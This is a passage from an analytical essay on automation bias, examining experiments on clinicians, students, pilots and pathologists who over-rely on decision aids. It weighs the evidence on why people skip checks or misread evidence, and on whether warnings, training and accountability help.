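This can't be the whole explanation, however. Assume that any student who did without the page when the alerts were off would also have done without it when they were incorrect. Even if all 76 added scenarios ended in an error, the other 127 must account for the remaining 92 of the 168 errors. With the alerts off, those 127 had produced 73. Incorrect alerts therefore added at least 19 errors where the student would not have opened the page anyway, which is about a quarter of the 72 additional errors. (The assumption may not hold for everyone. Each scenario in which a student opened the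 page only because the alerts were on lowers this minimum by one.)

Neither of the two main explanations accounts for these additional errors, at least as far as the drug reference is concerned. The students would not have opened the reference even without the alerts, so the alerts did not make them check it less, and they cannot have misread a page they never saw. Something else must have changed when the alerts were on.

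The students may have read the patient history less carefully. It contained the conditions, allergies and test results that could make a medicine dangerous, but a student who expects the system to catch problems may type in the list of medicines without comparing it with the history. This would be reduced sampling or inattentive processing of the history. The record of opened pages can't show it, because the history was on the screen.

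Alternatively, they may have read the history, suspected a problem and then taken the absence of an alert as reassurance. This is discounting if their own knowledge deserved more weight than the missing alert, but it may have been reasonable, since they had heard that the alerts were highly accurate.

The kinds of error students made are only weak evidence of how much each cause contributes. Lyell and colleagues counted errors across all nine scenarios, including those with interruptions. With incorrect alerts, students prescribed an unsuitable drug in 32.6% of scenarios, up from 17.6%, and missed a dangerous interaction in 16.9%, up from 8.6%. Missed wrong doses rose less, from 17.0% to 20.2%. If incorrect alerts mainly stop people from using what they already know, errors that students can recognise from memory should increase most. Unsuitable drugs may well be easier to recognise than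 wrong doses, but it is less obvious why interactions would be. Students may also have missed most of the wrong doses even without alerts, leaving little room for an increase.

Experienced doctors could be more susceptible to wrong advice than these students, or less. They recognise more of the dangerous prescriptions from memory, so their performance could drop further if they stop using that knowledge, but they may also be more willing to act on a suspicion without an alert. Lyell and colleagues expect a clinician's knowledge to affect checking considerably, but their experiment did not test this.

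### Errors after opening the page

With the alerts off, students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine still prescribed it in 40 of 113 scenarios. Automation bias cannot explain these errors, because the students had no aid that could mislead them. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had checked that the pages contained clear and sufficient information. But each page covers many topics, and the student had to find the relevant statement and connect it with a detail in the patient history. Some students probably read only the section on dosage when the problem was an interaction, so their check was incomplete although they had opened the right page.

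When the alerts were incorrect, 17 errors followed 37 opened pages. Without alerts, 35.4% of opened pages were followed by an error, so about 13 of the 17 would be expected anyway. That leaves about four to attribute to the incorrect alerts, and the small numbers make even those uncertain. Lyell and colleagues compare errors after an opened page with "looking-but-not-seeing" in earlier experiments, and they cite Manzey and colleagues, who suggest that automation leads people to put less mental effort into the evidence. The experiment provides little evidence of such an effect on omission errors, but it doesn't rule one out, because the few students who still opened the page may have been unusually careful and might have made fewer errors than average without alerts.

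Commission errors are different because a confusing page cannot explain them by itself. Students left out the safe medicine in 51 of 111 scenarios (45.9%) when they had opened the page that contradicted the false alert, compared with 96 of 116 (82.8%) when they had not. (The omission errors happen to include the same two percentages.) A student who found the page on a safe medicine confusing and saw no alert would normally prescribe it anyway. With the alerts off, students left out the safe medicine in only 7.9% of scenarios, whether or not they had looked it up. The false alert therefore probably contributed to most of the 51 errors.

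How it contributed is unclear, because the researchers did not ask the students what they had read. Some students may have discounted the reference, despite the instruction to trust it over the alerts, while others may not have noticed any disagreement. To confirm that an interaction alert was false, a student had to read the whole list on the reference page and know the other names a drug might appear under. A student who could not find the interaction might reasonably have wondered whether they had overlooked it. Leaving out a medicine may also have felt like the safer mistake, as shutting down the reactor did in Skitka's scenarios.

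As in the Berlin experiments, the share of errors that follow a check depends largely on how often people check. Students had opened the page before 17 of the 185 omission errors (9%) and 51 of the 147 commission errors (35%), although the error rate after opening the page was 45.9% for both types.

### Whether skipping the page caused the errors

Lyell and colleagues consider it "very likely" that the association between reduced checking and errors is causal, because students who check less are less likely to discover the error. The experiment is good evidence that incorrect alerts caused both the drop in opened pages and the rise in omission errors, because the researchers decided which scenarios had incorrect alerts and every student worked with and without them. But the students chose whether to open a page, so the difference in errors between those who did and those who did not could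 have causes other than checking.

The most serious alternative explanation is that students open the page because they already suspect a problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 40 recognise from memory that the medicine is dangerous and do not prescribe it, and 30 of those open the page to confirm the danger. The other 60 do not recognise the danger, and all of them prescribe the medicine. Of these, 20 open the page out of routine and overlook the warning, and 40 do not open it. The error rate is therefore 40% among the 50 students who open the page and 80% among the 50 who do not. These figures are close to those in the experiment, even though the page changes no decisions in this example.

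Diligence could have a similar effect. Thirty-four of the students opened at least one page in every scenario, while 11 never opened any. Those 34 may also have read the patient histories more carefully, in which case they would have made fewer errors even without the reference.

Knowledge can also make checking look less useful than it is. A student who knows a medicine well may see no need to look it up and will still get the prescription right, which lowers the error rate among those who do not check. This may be one reason why, in the short scenarios without alerts, the error rate did not differ significantly between students who opened the page (40.3%) and those who did not (51.7%). In the longer scenarios the difference was much larger (29.4% against 62.3%).

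If students who opened pages were simply better prescribers, they should also have made fewer errors in the scenarios with correct alerts. They made almost as many, with an error rate of 7.5% after opening the page and 9.0% without opening it. This is only weak evidence against diligence as the main explanation, because the correct alerts had already prevented most of the errors that a more diligent student could have avoided. It is even weaker evidence about suspicion, because the alert would have given every student a reason to suspect the medicine.

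In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, students who made commission errors spent 23.6% of their time on the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. This difference does not settle whether too little checking caused the errors, since, as in AutoCAMS, people may look longer because they have noticed a conflict. Students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load, which also has several possible explanations.

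The students' own reasons for overriding false alerts are better evidence that the reference helped. Lyell and colleagues report that many cited the drug information, and one wrote that it listed no interaction. Some may have decided before looking and cited the page only to justify their decision. This is unlikely to be true of all of them, since few medical students would know from memory that a plausible-sounding interaction does not exist. Opening the page therefore probably prevented some commission errors, though it is unclear how many.

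The 9.3 points attributed to less frequent checking do not show how much errors would fall if students checked more. If everyone had opened the page on the dangerous medicine, and those who originally had not then made errors at the same rate as those who had, the omission error rate with incorrect alerts would have fallen from 77.1% to 45.9%. This drop of 31 points is more than three times as large because universal checking would also help the many students who did not look up the medicine even when the alerts were off. Under the same assumption, the rate for false alerts would fall from 64.8% to 45.9%, so nearly half of the students would still follow wrong advice.

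Both estimates depend on the assumption that students who skipped the page would have used it as well as those who opened it. The real benefit would be smaller if students mostly opened the page because they already suspected something, but it could be about as large as estimated if those who skipped it were just as capable but trusted the alerts. The researchers could test this by having the software open the relevant page automatically in a random half of the scenarios. The students' knowledge, diligence and suspicions would then be the same on average in both halves, so any difference in errors would result from seeing the page.

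## Workload, task complexity and the case for a single attentional cause

Leaving a page unopened, skimming a patient's history and looking at a reading without registering it may all have the same cause. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (one of the AutoCAMS researchers) proposed that people make these errors because they withdraw attention from the automated part of their work. Someone who withdraws most of their attention never opens the reading that contradicts the aid, while someone who withdraws less opens it but does not take it in.

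Their model starts with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to be inattentive towards a particular system. This tendency depends on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the task it performs. It also depends on the person's attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability. Whether the person then pays less attention depends on the situation, such as what else they have to do and what state they are in.

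Suppose a doctor trusts computers and has used accurate prescribing software for a year. On a quiet morning, the doctor may still check the drug reference before signing a prescription. When the waiting room is full, the doctor may only glance at the screen and sign, knowing less about whether the medicine is safe. Usually the software is right and nothing goes wrong, but when it is wrong, the doctor makes an omission or commission error.

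The tendency then strengthens when inattention has no bad consequences and weakens after a noticeable failure. The Berlin researchers proposed the same learning process for reliable aids.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study of people classifying ships with an automated aid, raises the possibility that operators with a heavy workload stop keeping track of how well the aid performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. They would then be slow to notice that a good aid had become worse. The participants had only one task, so this remains a suggestion.

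### What a single cause predicts

If withdrawn attention causes both incomplete checking and inattentive processing, anything that draws attention away from the aid should increase both. Suppose people with nothing else to do open 90% of the necessary readings and register 95% of those they open. With a demanding second task, both figures should fall, perhaps to 70% and 80%. If the two errors have separate causes, the second task might reduce only the number of readings people open. If the cause is shared, the people who skip many readings should also be the ones who misread those they open.

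The prescribing experiment comes close to such a test. With incorrect alerts, students opened the page on the dangerous medicine less often and made somewhat more errors after opening it. The model predicts both changes, but the second is too uncertain to provide much evidence.

In the training experiments by Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen one function of the aid fail checked that function more, but not the others. This fits the model less well. Parasuraman and Manzey could reply that people learn how much attention each function needs. The model would then fit the results, but it would no longer predict that a failure of one function makes people check the others more.

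Discounting is harder to explain with the model. A student who can report that the nitrogen flow was low, but follows the aid anyway, has paid attention to the reading. The doctor who trusts the alerts over the reference book only because they have seen far more correct alerts than correct entries has also paid attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention contributes to automation bias, which does not rule out errors of judgement as another cause.

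Attention might still affect how people weigh evidence they have noticed. In the air traffic experiment that Strickland and colleagues modelled, wrong advice clearly slowed the build-up of contrary evidence only when participants also had to watch for certain call signs. If that slowing reflects discounting rather than inattentive processing, people discount contrary evidence more when they are busy.

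### Whether the errors require competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Much of the support for this comes from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. They caught about 33% of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant and about 82% if it alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the engine was the only task, people caught nearly all of the failures.

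That experiment involved monitoring, where a person only has to look at a gauge at the right moment. Diagnosis is different, and in a 2017 systematic review, Lyell and Coiera questioned whether the same rule applies to it. They found 890 papers and included 40, six of them from health care. Each included study had a task that participants could also do by hand and an aid whose output they could verify. They noted whether participants had other tasks and rated how complex it was to verify the aid's output.

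They also found automation bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring and where verification was complex. The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings, for instance, had no second task. Competing tasks therefore do not seem necessary for automation bias, even if they make it worse.

The association with complexity is less certain because it comes from comparisons between studies. Diagnosis and monitoring experiments differ in their participants and aids as well as in how much work it takes to check the aid. Few of the 40 studies tested whether people with the aid made significantly more errors than people without it, so some of the errors might have occurred even without the aid.

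In the prescribing experiment, the researchers interrupted students during some scenarios, which is a mild form of competition for attention. Incorrect alerts raised the omission error rate by 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points in short, long and interrupted scenarios alike, and the researchers found no effect of interruptions on automation bias. But the interruptions were temporary, whereas a pilot who has to steer must do so continuously, so the result is weak evidence about the tasks Parasuraman and Manzey had in mind.

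### Verification complexity

Verification complexity is the number of items and mental steps a person needs to determine whether the aid is right. A pilot can verify an engine warning by glancing at one gauge, but verifying a diagnosis in AutoCAMS usually requires comparing several readings.

The complexity of verifying a task differs from its difficulty, which researchers have measured as the share of people who get the answer right. A task can be difficult without being complex to verify. For example, some participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues did not know the rules for counting emissions, so fewer steps would not have helped them.

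Complexity can produce errors even if people give every step the same attention. Suppose a check succeeds only if a person gets every step right, and that the chance of doing so is 95% for each step. Suppose also that each step costs 1, the aid is right 95% of the time and following wrong advice costs 100. By the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

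| Steps in the check | Chance of detecting an error | Average loss prevented | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 81% | 4.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 66% | 3.3 | 8 |

Checking is worth the effort when it takes four steps but not when it takes five. At five steps, even a person with no other task and plenty of attention would have good reason to stop checking, and would then miss more of the aid's errors. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, people checked less when faults were complex, which fits this calculation but also fits the idea that complex checks exhaust people's attention.

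### Cognitive load

Lyell and Coiera proposed that cognitive load links these findings. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity to hold and work with information. A second task adds to it, and so does a complex check. On this view, people rely on the aid when the load becomes too great, whether it comes from one task or several. This would keep much of the attentional model but drop the requirement for competing tasks.

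The prescribing experiment did not support the proposal. Students made no more automation bias errors in scenarios with eight medicines than in those with three. But adding medicines may not have been the best way to make verification more complex. A student checking whether one dose is too high needs the same information however many medicines there are. Only checking for interactions clearly takes more work, because the student has to look for more names in the list on the reference page.

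Lyell and colleagues also found that students who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load than those who avoided them, the reverse of what the proposal seems to predict. This was true both with incorrect alerts and with no alerts. Without alerts, no aid could have encouraged the students to make less effort, so some of the association must have another explanation.

Researchers usually measure load by asking people to rate it themselves. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes several such scales, including the Paas scale, a nine-point rating of how much mental effort a task required. It points out that people give these ratings in retrospect. The ratings therefore reflect what the person did as well as what the task demanded. Someone who never opens the drug reference has less to read and compare, and so reports less effort.

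High demands could therefore cause errors even though the people who make the errors report a low load. In this hypothetical example, 100 students complete a simple scenario and a complex one, then rate their effort from 1 to 9:

| | Students who check | Average rating | Students who do not check | Average rating | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scenario | 60 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 4.2 |
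| Complex scenario | 30 | 7 | 70 | 4 | 4.9 |

The complex scenario demands more effort and discourages 30 students from checking. Within each scenario, however, students who do not check report less effort than those who do. If most errors come from students who do not check, errors will be associated with low effort ratings, even though the higher demand caused many of those errors.

Noticing the danger may also raise the load. A student who sees that a medicine could harm the patient has to decide what to do about it, which takes more effort than moving on. In that case, the low load is a result of missing the danger rather than a cause of it.

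The lower ratings therefore do not refute the proposal. The finding that complexity made no difference is better evidence against it, because the researchers controlled the complexity. However, the strength of that evidence depends on how well eight medicines test verification complexity.

### Time pressure

Time pressure should mainly reduce sampling, because people have less time to look at the evidence. It may also lead them to read carelessly. And if it makes their own judgements worse, they have a good reason to give the aid more weight.

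In two experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for dangerous items, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the person inspected the image, time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. If people had compensated by relying more on a highly reliable aid, time pressure should have harmed them less. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only the people working alone. In most cases, people with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, so giving it too little weight was also a problem.

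Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), a pathologist who had been right before agreed with the AI when it was wrong. In another 29, a pathologist who had been wrong before agreed with the AI when it was right. By this measure the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

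The 7% figure is hard to interpret. A pathologist could make this error only on images that they had first judged correctly and the AI had judged wrongly, so the rate among those images must have been higher. But people's estimates also vary without any advice, and someone who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many of the 38 changes came from this ordinary variation.

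Time pressure did not change the number of these errors, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but there were so few errors, and they varied so widely in size, that the difference could easily be due to chance.

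The evidence is firmer that time pressure changed how much weight the pathologists gave the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. They also had more reason to rely on the AI, because their average error without it rose from 13.55 points to 15.29, so the extra weight may not reflect greater bias.

A standard formula gives the best weight for the AI when two estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. If h is the typical size of the person's error and a that of the AI's, the weight is

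h² / (h² + a²).

Suppose the AI's typical error was also 13.55. Without time pressure, the pathologists should have given its advice a weight of 0.50. With time pressure, they should have raised the weight to 15.29² / (15.29² + 13.55²), or 0.56. Their actual increase was also 0.06. These figures would change with the AI's actual accuracy and how much its errors overlapped with the pathologists', but relying more on the AI under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake.

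The scale measures how far an estimate moved but ignores the direction. Suppose a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the pathologist then says 25%. The score is 5 / (25 + 5), or 0.17, although the estimate moved away from the advice. If hurried estimates are less consistent, the score could rise even though people pay no more attention to the AI. In a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the AI's prediction also had more influence under time pressure, with a coefficient of 0.48 compared with 0.41.

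The same study provides some evidence on the personal factors in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. Pathologists with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years, after adjustment for confidence, but only two participants were in the less experienced group. Pathologists who were more confident in their first estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Both results could reflect better judgement as easily as more attention.

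### Sleep loss

Lack of sleep makes it harder to pay attention, so under the simplest version of the attentional account, tired people should check less and make more errors. In 2011 the Berlin laboratory published an AutoCAMS experiment that found the opposite. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. This happened during the day for half of the students and at night for the rest.

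Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of 16 at night. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The students also checked more at night, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

The researchers suggest that tired people know they are more likely to make mistakes and compensate by being more careful. The students rated their effort as higher at night. They were also slower at one of their secondary tasks, responding to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments. They seem to have taken attention away from this task to check the aid. Checking depended on how they divided their attention, so a tired person with less of it overall could still give enough to the aid.

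The experiment also gives better evidence than most that checking prevents errors. The researchers decided which students received the wrong diagnosis at night, so the two groups should have been about equally knowledgeable and diligent. But working at night may have changed how students read the evidence as well as how much of it they opened, so the result does not isolate the effect of checking.

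The click log for the daytime group is clearer evidence of incomplete checking. All nine students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. The seven who followed it had opened 61.5% of them on average, so at most four can have checked completely. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything.

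These seven students had also checked less and less as the session went on, while the other nine remained careful. This is the clearest sign in the Berlin experiments that a reliable aid can lead people to stop checking, as the attentional model predicts. The students had seen 36 correct diagnoses by then, more than in the earlier experiments that found no significant decline. However, the evidence comes from seven people whom the researchers singled out after they had made the error. The analysis also included the wrong diagnosis, so checking on that fault accounts for part of the decline.

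### Stakes and motivation

Low stakes should reduce sampling first, because checking matters less when an error would do less harm. People may also learn less about the aid. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises the possibility that people put less effort into tracking an aid's reliability when they think it matters little to the outcome. Higher stakes should have less effect on people who believe the aid is more accurate than the evidence, because checking would seem pointless to them.

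The sleep experiment suggests that people can check more when they want to. The students received a fixed €150, so they did not earn more by being careful at night, and their awareness of the risk seems to have been enough to motivate them. But motivation cannot help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error, which may be why the bonus offered by Beck and colleagues made no difference.

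Experiments may exaggerate how often professionals fail to check, because the stakes in a laboratory are low. But participants also know that someone is observing them, which may make them more careful than on an ordinary working day.

### Different mechanisms behind "over-reliance"

Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that the word "over-reliance" hides a variety of mechanisms, drawing on their research into software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers who used the software missed more of the cancers it failed to mark than did readers who saw the same images without it. Complacency is one possible explanation, but the software could also have led them to miss a tumour in other ways.

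A reader might spend less time on unmarked areas, as the attentional model predicts. Another might see the tumour, be unsure whether it is cancer and take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. This reader has examined the image properly but relied too heavily on the software, or perhaps reasonably if it rarely misses such tumours. The software might also make readers stricter about what they report. If it marks many harmless spots, readers get used to dismissing suspicious features and may apply the same standard to unmarked ones.

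All these readers would make the same omission error, but telling them to look more carefully would help only the one who had neglected the unmarked areas. Alberdi and colleagues warned that treating these errors as simple over-reliance can lead to training or procedures that do not address some of the causes.

An eye tracker could identify readers who never looked at the tumour. To distinguish readers who looked but didn't notice it from those who noticed and dismissed it, an experimenter could ask them to point out every feature they had considered, including those they decided not to report. If readers with the software pointed out the tumour as often as readers without the software but reported it less often, a lack of attention could not explain the difference.

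### Wrong advice and missing advice

Separate causes would also be plausible if wrong advice and missing advice affected people differently. In 2015 Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two in a process-control simulation. Two groups first received several correct diagnoses from an aid. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis without warning and gave the other group no diagnosis. A third group worked without the aid throughout.

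While the aid was correct, people who had it diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. They did worse when it gave a wrong diagnosis or none at all, but a wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy much more. People whose aid had stopped giving advice mainly took longer. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of missing advice to complacency and the larger effect of wrong advice to automation bias.

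If people had only become less attentive or lost practice while the aid was working, performance should have fallen about equally in both groups. The extra errors after a wrong diagnosis suggest that the advice itself misled people. They may have checked only the readings relevant to it, seen what it led them to expect, or given it more weight than the evidence.

But the two failures also differ in how noticeable they are. When a diagnosis fails to appear, people can see that they have to find the fault themselves, so they return their attention to the readings. A wrong diagnosis looks like the correct ones before it and gives them no reason to check the readings. The attentional model can therefore explain the same result.

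This kind of missing advice also differs from the missing alerts in the prescribing experiment. A doctor who sees no alert may conclude that the prescription is safe, but a participant who sees no diagnosis still has a fault to fix. The finding that wrong advice is worse than missing advice may therefore not apply to aids that show an alert only when they detect a problem.

### How the attentional account can respond

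Supporters of the attentional model can accept most of these findings. In their view, trust, fatigue, time pressure and stakes can have different origins but all produce errors by changing how much attention people give to the evidence. The sleep experiment supports this, because the tired students seem to have avoided errors by giving the aid a larger share of their attention.

This reply makes the model untestable if researchers infer inattention from every error. They need to measure attention separately from the errors it is supposed to explain. The secondary task in AutoCAMS is one way to do this, because people who withdraw attention from the aid should have more left for responding to the symbol. In the sleep experiment, students responded faster during the day with the aid (1,907 milliseconds) than without it (2,006 milliseconds). But the aid had taken over much of their work, so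 the faster responses do not show that they were neglecting to check it.

A better test would give participants a long series of correct diagnoses and vary how demanding their other tasks are. The experimenters would log which readings participants opened and sometimes ask, right after they opened one, what it had shown. If demanding tasks made participants both open fewer readings and answer less accurately, a single attentional cause would be the simpler explanation. If participants opened fewer readings but remembered those they opened just as well, incomplete checking and inattentive processing would need separate explanations. The model would still not explain why anyone who reported a contradictory reading correctly then followed the aid.

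## What attempts to reduce the errors show about their cause

In the prescribing experiment, students chose whether to open the drug reference, so the researchers could not tell whether opening it prevented errors. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen group an intervention that should change how they check, such as a warning or a prompt. The groups should then be about equally knowledgeable and careful at the start, so the intervention probably caused any clear difference between them.

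To learn about the cause of the errors, the experimenter has to measure checking as well as errors:

| Checking | Errors | Likely explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | People had been checking too little | The intervention also made them read more carefully |
| Rises | Do not fall | People fail to process what they check | The extra checks missed the items that mattered |
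| Unchanged | Fall | People process the evidence better | They became reluctant to follow any advice, right or wrong |
| Unchanged | Do not fall | The intervention did not work | The study was too small to detect a change |

When both measures change, their sizes are informative. Suppose a prompt raises the share of people who make a complete check from 40% to 70%, and the error rate falls from 62% to 41%. If the prompt reduces errors only by getting people to check, and stops nobody from checking, then the 30 people in every 100 who changed their behaviour account for all 21 of the errors avoided. The effect of a complete check on these people is

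fall in error rate / rise in checking rate = 21 / 30 = 0.7.

If the prompt reduces errors only by making people check more, errors cannot fall by more than complete checks rise, because a check can prevent at most one error per decision. If errors fell by 40 percentage points while complete checks rose by only 10, the prompt must also have changed how people read or weighed the evidence.

Few experiments allow this calculation. In the Berlin training experiments, participants who saw the aid fail during practice checked more, but there were too few errors for a useful comparison. Many other studies recorded only errors.

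### Instructions, prompts and a second crew member

Skitka tested several remedies in a second study with the same flight simulation. Of her 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

A third of the crews learned in normal training that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and the map. Another third learned that they must check every message. The remaining third received the same order, and their training also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids. It described omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every message.

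The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error. Training affected only commission errors:

| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about the bias | 2.59 |

Skitka concluded that learning about the bias reduced commission errors and that being ordered to check did not. Both conclusions are uncertain. With 32 crews in each group and the spread of scores she gives, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the order runs from about 1.5 fewer errors to 0.4 more. Skitka reports the further drop from 3.31 to 2.59 as significant, but the same calculation gives an interval from about 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more. Only the whole drop from 3.84 to 2.59 is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the order may have contributed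 to it.

Skitka did not record checking, so the drop in commission errors has several possible explanations. The students who learned about the bias may have looked at the gauges more often before responding to a message. They may have looked just as often as the others but read the gauges more carefully, or trusted them more when they disagreed with the aid. They may also have become slower to follow any message, including correct ones. Skitka analysed only the two kinds of error in this study, so it is unclear whether the students who made fewer commission errors also ignored more good advice.

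The training did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, even though it taught students to watch the instruments when the aid was silent. A general increase in vigilance should have reduced both kinds of error. The lesson seems to have worked mainly when a message appeared, perhaps because students needed a message to remind them of it. This explanation is equally consistent with students checking messages more and with their trusting messages less.

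Skitka found no significant difference in errors between pairs and single students, which is surprising if people err only because they do not look. On average, crews followed the aid on 3.25 of the six misleading messages, or 54%. If two students each had a 54% chance of being misled, independently of each other, and either could correct the other, both would be misled only 29% of the time, or on about 1.8 of the six messages. The second student therefore seems to have added little independent checking.

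The multiplications may have kept the co-pilots from looking at the gauge. The co-pilots may also have left the monitoring to their partners, since people often make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. But a co-pilot could have looked at the gauge and been misled in the same way as the pilot, or noticed the mistake and not spoken up in time. Only a record of what each student looked at and said could distinguish these possibilities.

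### Making people accountable

If people skip checking to save effort, they should check more when they expect to have to justify their decisions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported on two flight-simulation experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors.

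That comparison is between people who did and did not feel accountable, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between students who did and did not open the drug reference. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable, check the instruments and avoid errors without the feeling causing the other two. The 1998 study of pilots is a better test, because Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also assigned accountability to some of the pilots. Assigning it had no significant effect on their performance. The link between accountability, checking and errors appeared only when Mosier and colleagues afterwards compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

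Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little to that feeling. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, that had a different result. Participants checked the aid more and made fewer errors when the experimenters held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

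The sampling explanation predicts this combination of more checking and fewer errors. But accountability gives people a reason to do everything more carefully, including reading the gauges they would have looked at anyway. Kupfer and colleagues attribute the result to both more verification and deeper processing. Even when accountability reduces errors, it is therefore a poor way to separate the two causes.

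An experiment on combat identification, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, compared aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. The 52 undergraduates made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters made accountable. The accountable participants may have searched the scene more thoroughly, or they may have noticed sooner that the aid was poor and relied on it less. The reported result covers only errors, so it fits either explanation.

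### Warnings in a hiring task

Kupfer and colleagues recorded both checking and the quality of decisions. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose the five best of ten applicants for a job, then did the same for a second job. The first level showed a computer's rating of each applicant's suitability. The second level contained each applicant's background, with detail pages on education, abilities and personality. The third level contained a chatbot's conversation with the applicant about personality.

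In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only on the second level.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group received only a description of the dashboard. The second group also learned that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems sometimes made errors and that checking was essential. The third group learned that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

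The table compares the control group with the group that received the error warning:

| | Task 1, control | Task 1, warned | Task 2, control | Task 2, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Chatbot pages visited | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Seconds spent below the first level | 310 | 231 | 344 | 337 |
| Correct choices out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.46 | 4.39 |

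The rise in detail pages was significant in the first task, and the rise in chatbot pages was significant in the second. The number of correct choices did not differ significantly in either task. At first sight, this suggests that people checked more but failed to process what they checked.

The results do not support that conclusion, because the experiment was unlikely to detect the expected improvement. Across all participants, those who visited more detail pages in the first task made more correct choices (correlation 0.49). The warning raised the number of detail pages visited by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the number of correct choices was about 0.8. If visiting the pages caused the whole correlation, the warning should have added about 0.26 correct choices (0.67 × 0.49 × 0.8). The warned group made 0.29 more correct choices than the control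 group. With about 30 people in each group, this difference is not significant, but it is close to what the sampling explanation predicts.

The second task gives the explanation less support. The same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.15, but the warned group did 0.07 worse. The 95% interval for the difference, roughly −0.5 to 0.3, includes the predicted gain. Checking increased significantly only on the chatbot level, where participants could not discover the dashboard's errors.

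The warned group also visited more pages without spending more time on them overall. In the first task, they averaged 121 seconds on the second level's overview pages, compared with the control group's 234, and spent only part of the difference on the detail pages. They therefore look more thorough by page count than by time spent. They may have known better where to look, or clicked through the pages quickly because the instructions told them to check.

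There was little room for improvement in any case. If both overrated applicants appeared in the dashboard's top five, someone who accepted that list without checking would have made three correct choices, and the control group already averaged more than four. Participants who received the warning did rate their own decisions as better, but the rating included whether they had considered all the information, so it partly measured how much they thought they had checked.

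The legal duty to verify did not significantly change checking or correct choices, although participants in that group reported feeling more responsible than the control group. Kupfer and colleagues mention earlier findings that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible only for the outcome. Those findings do not fully explain their result, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

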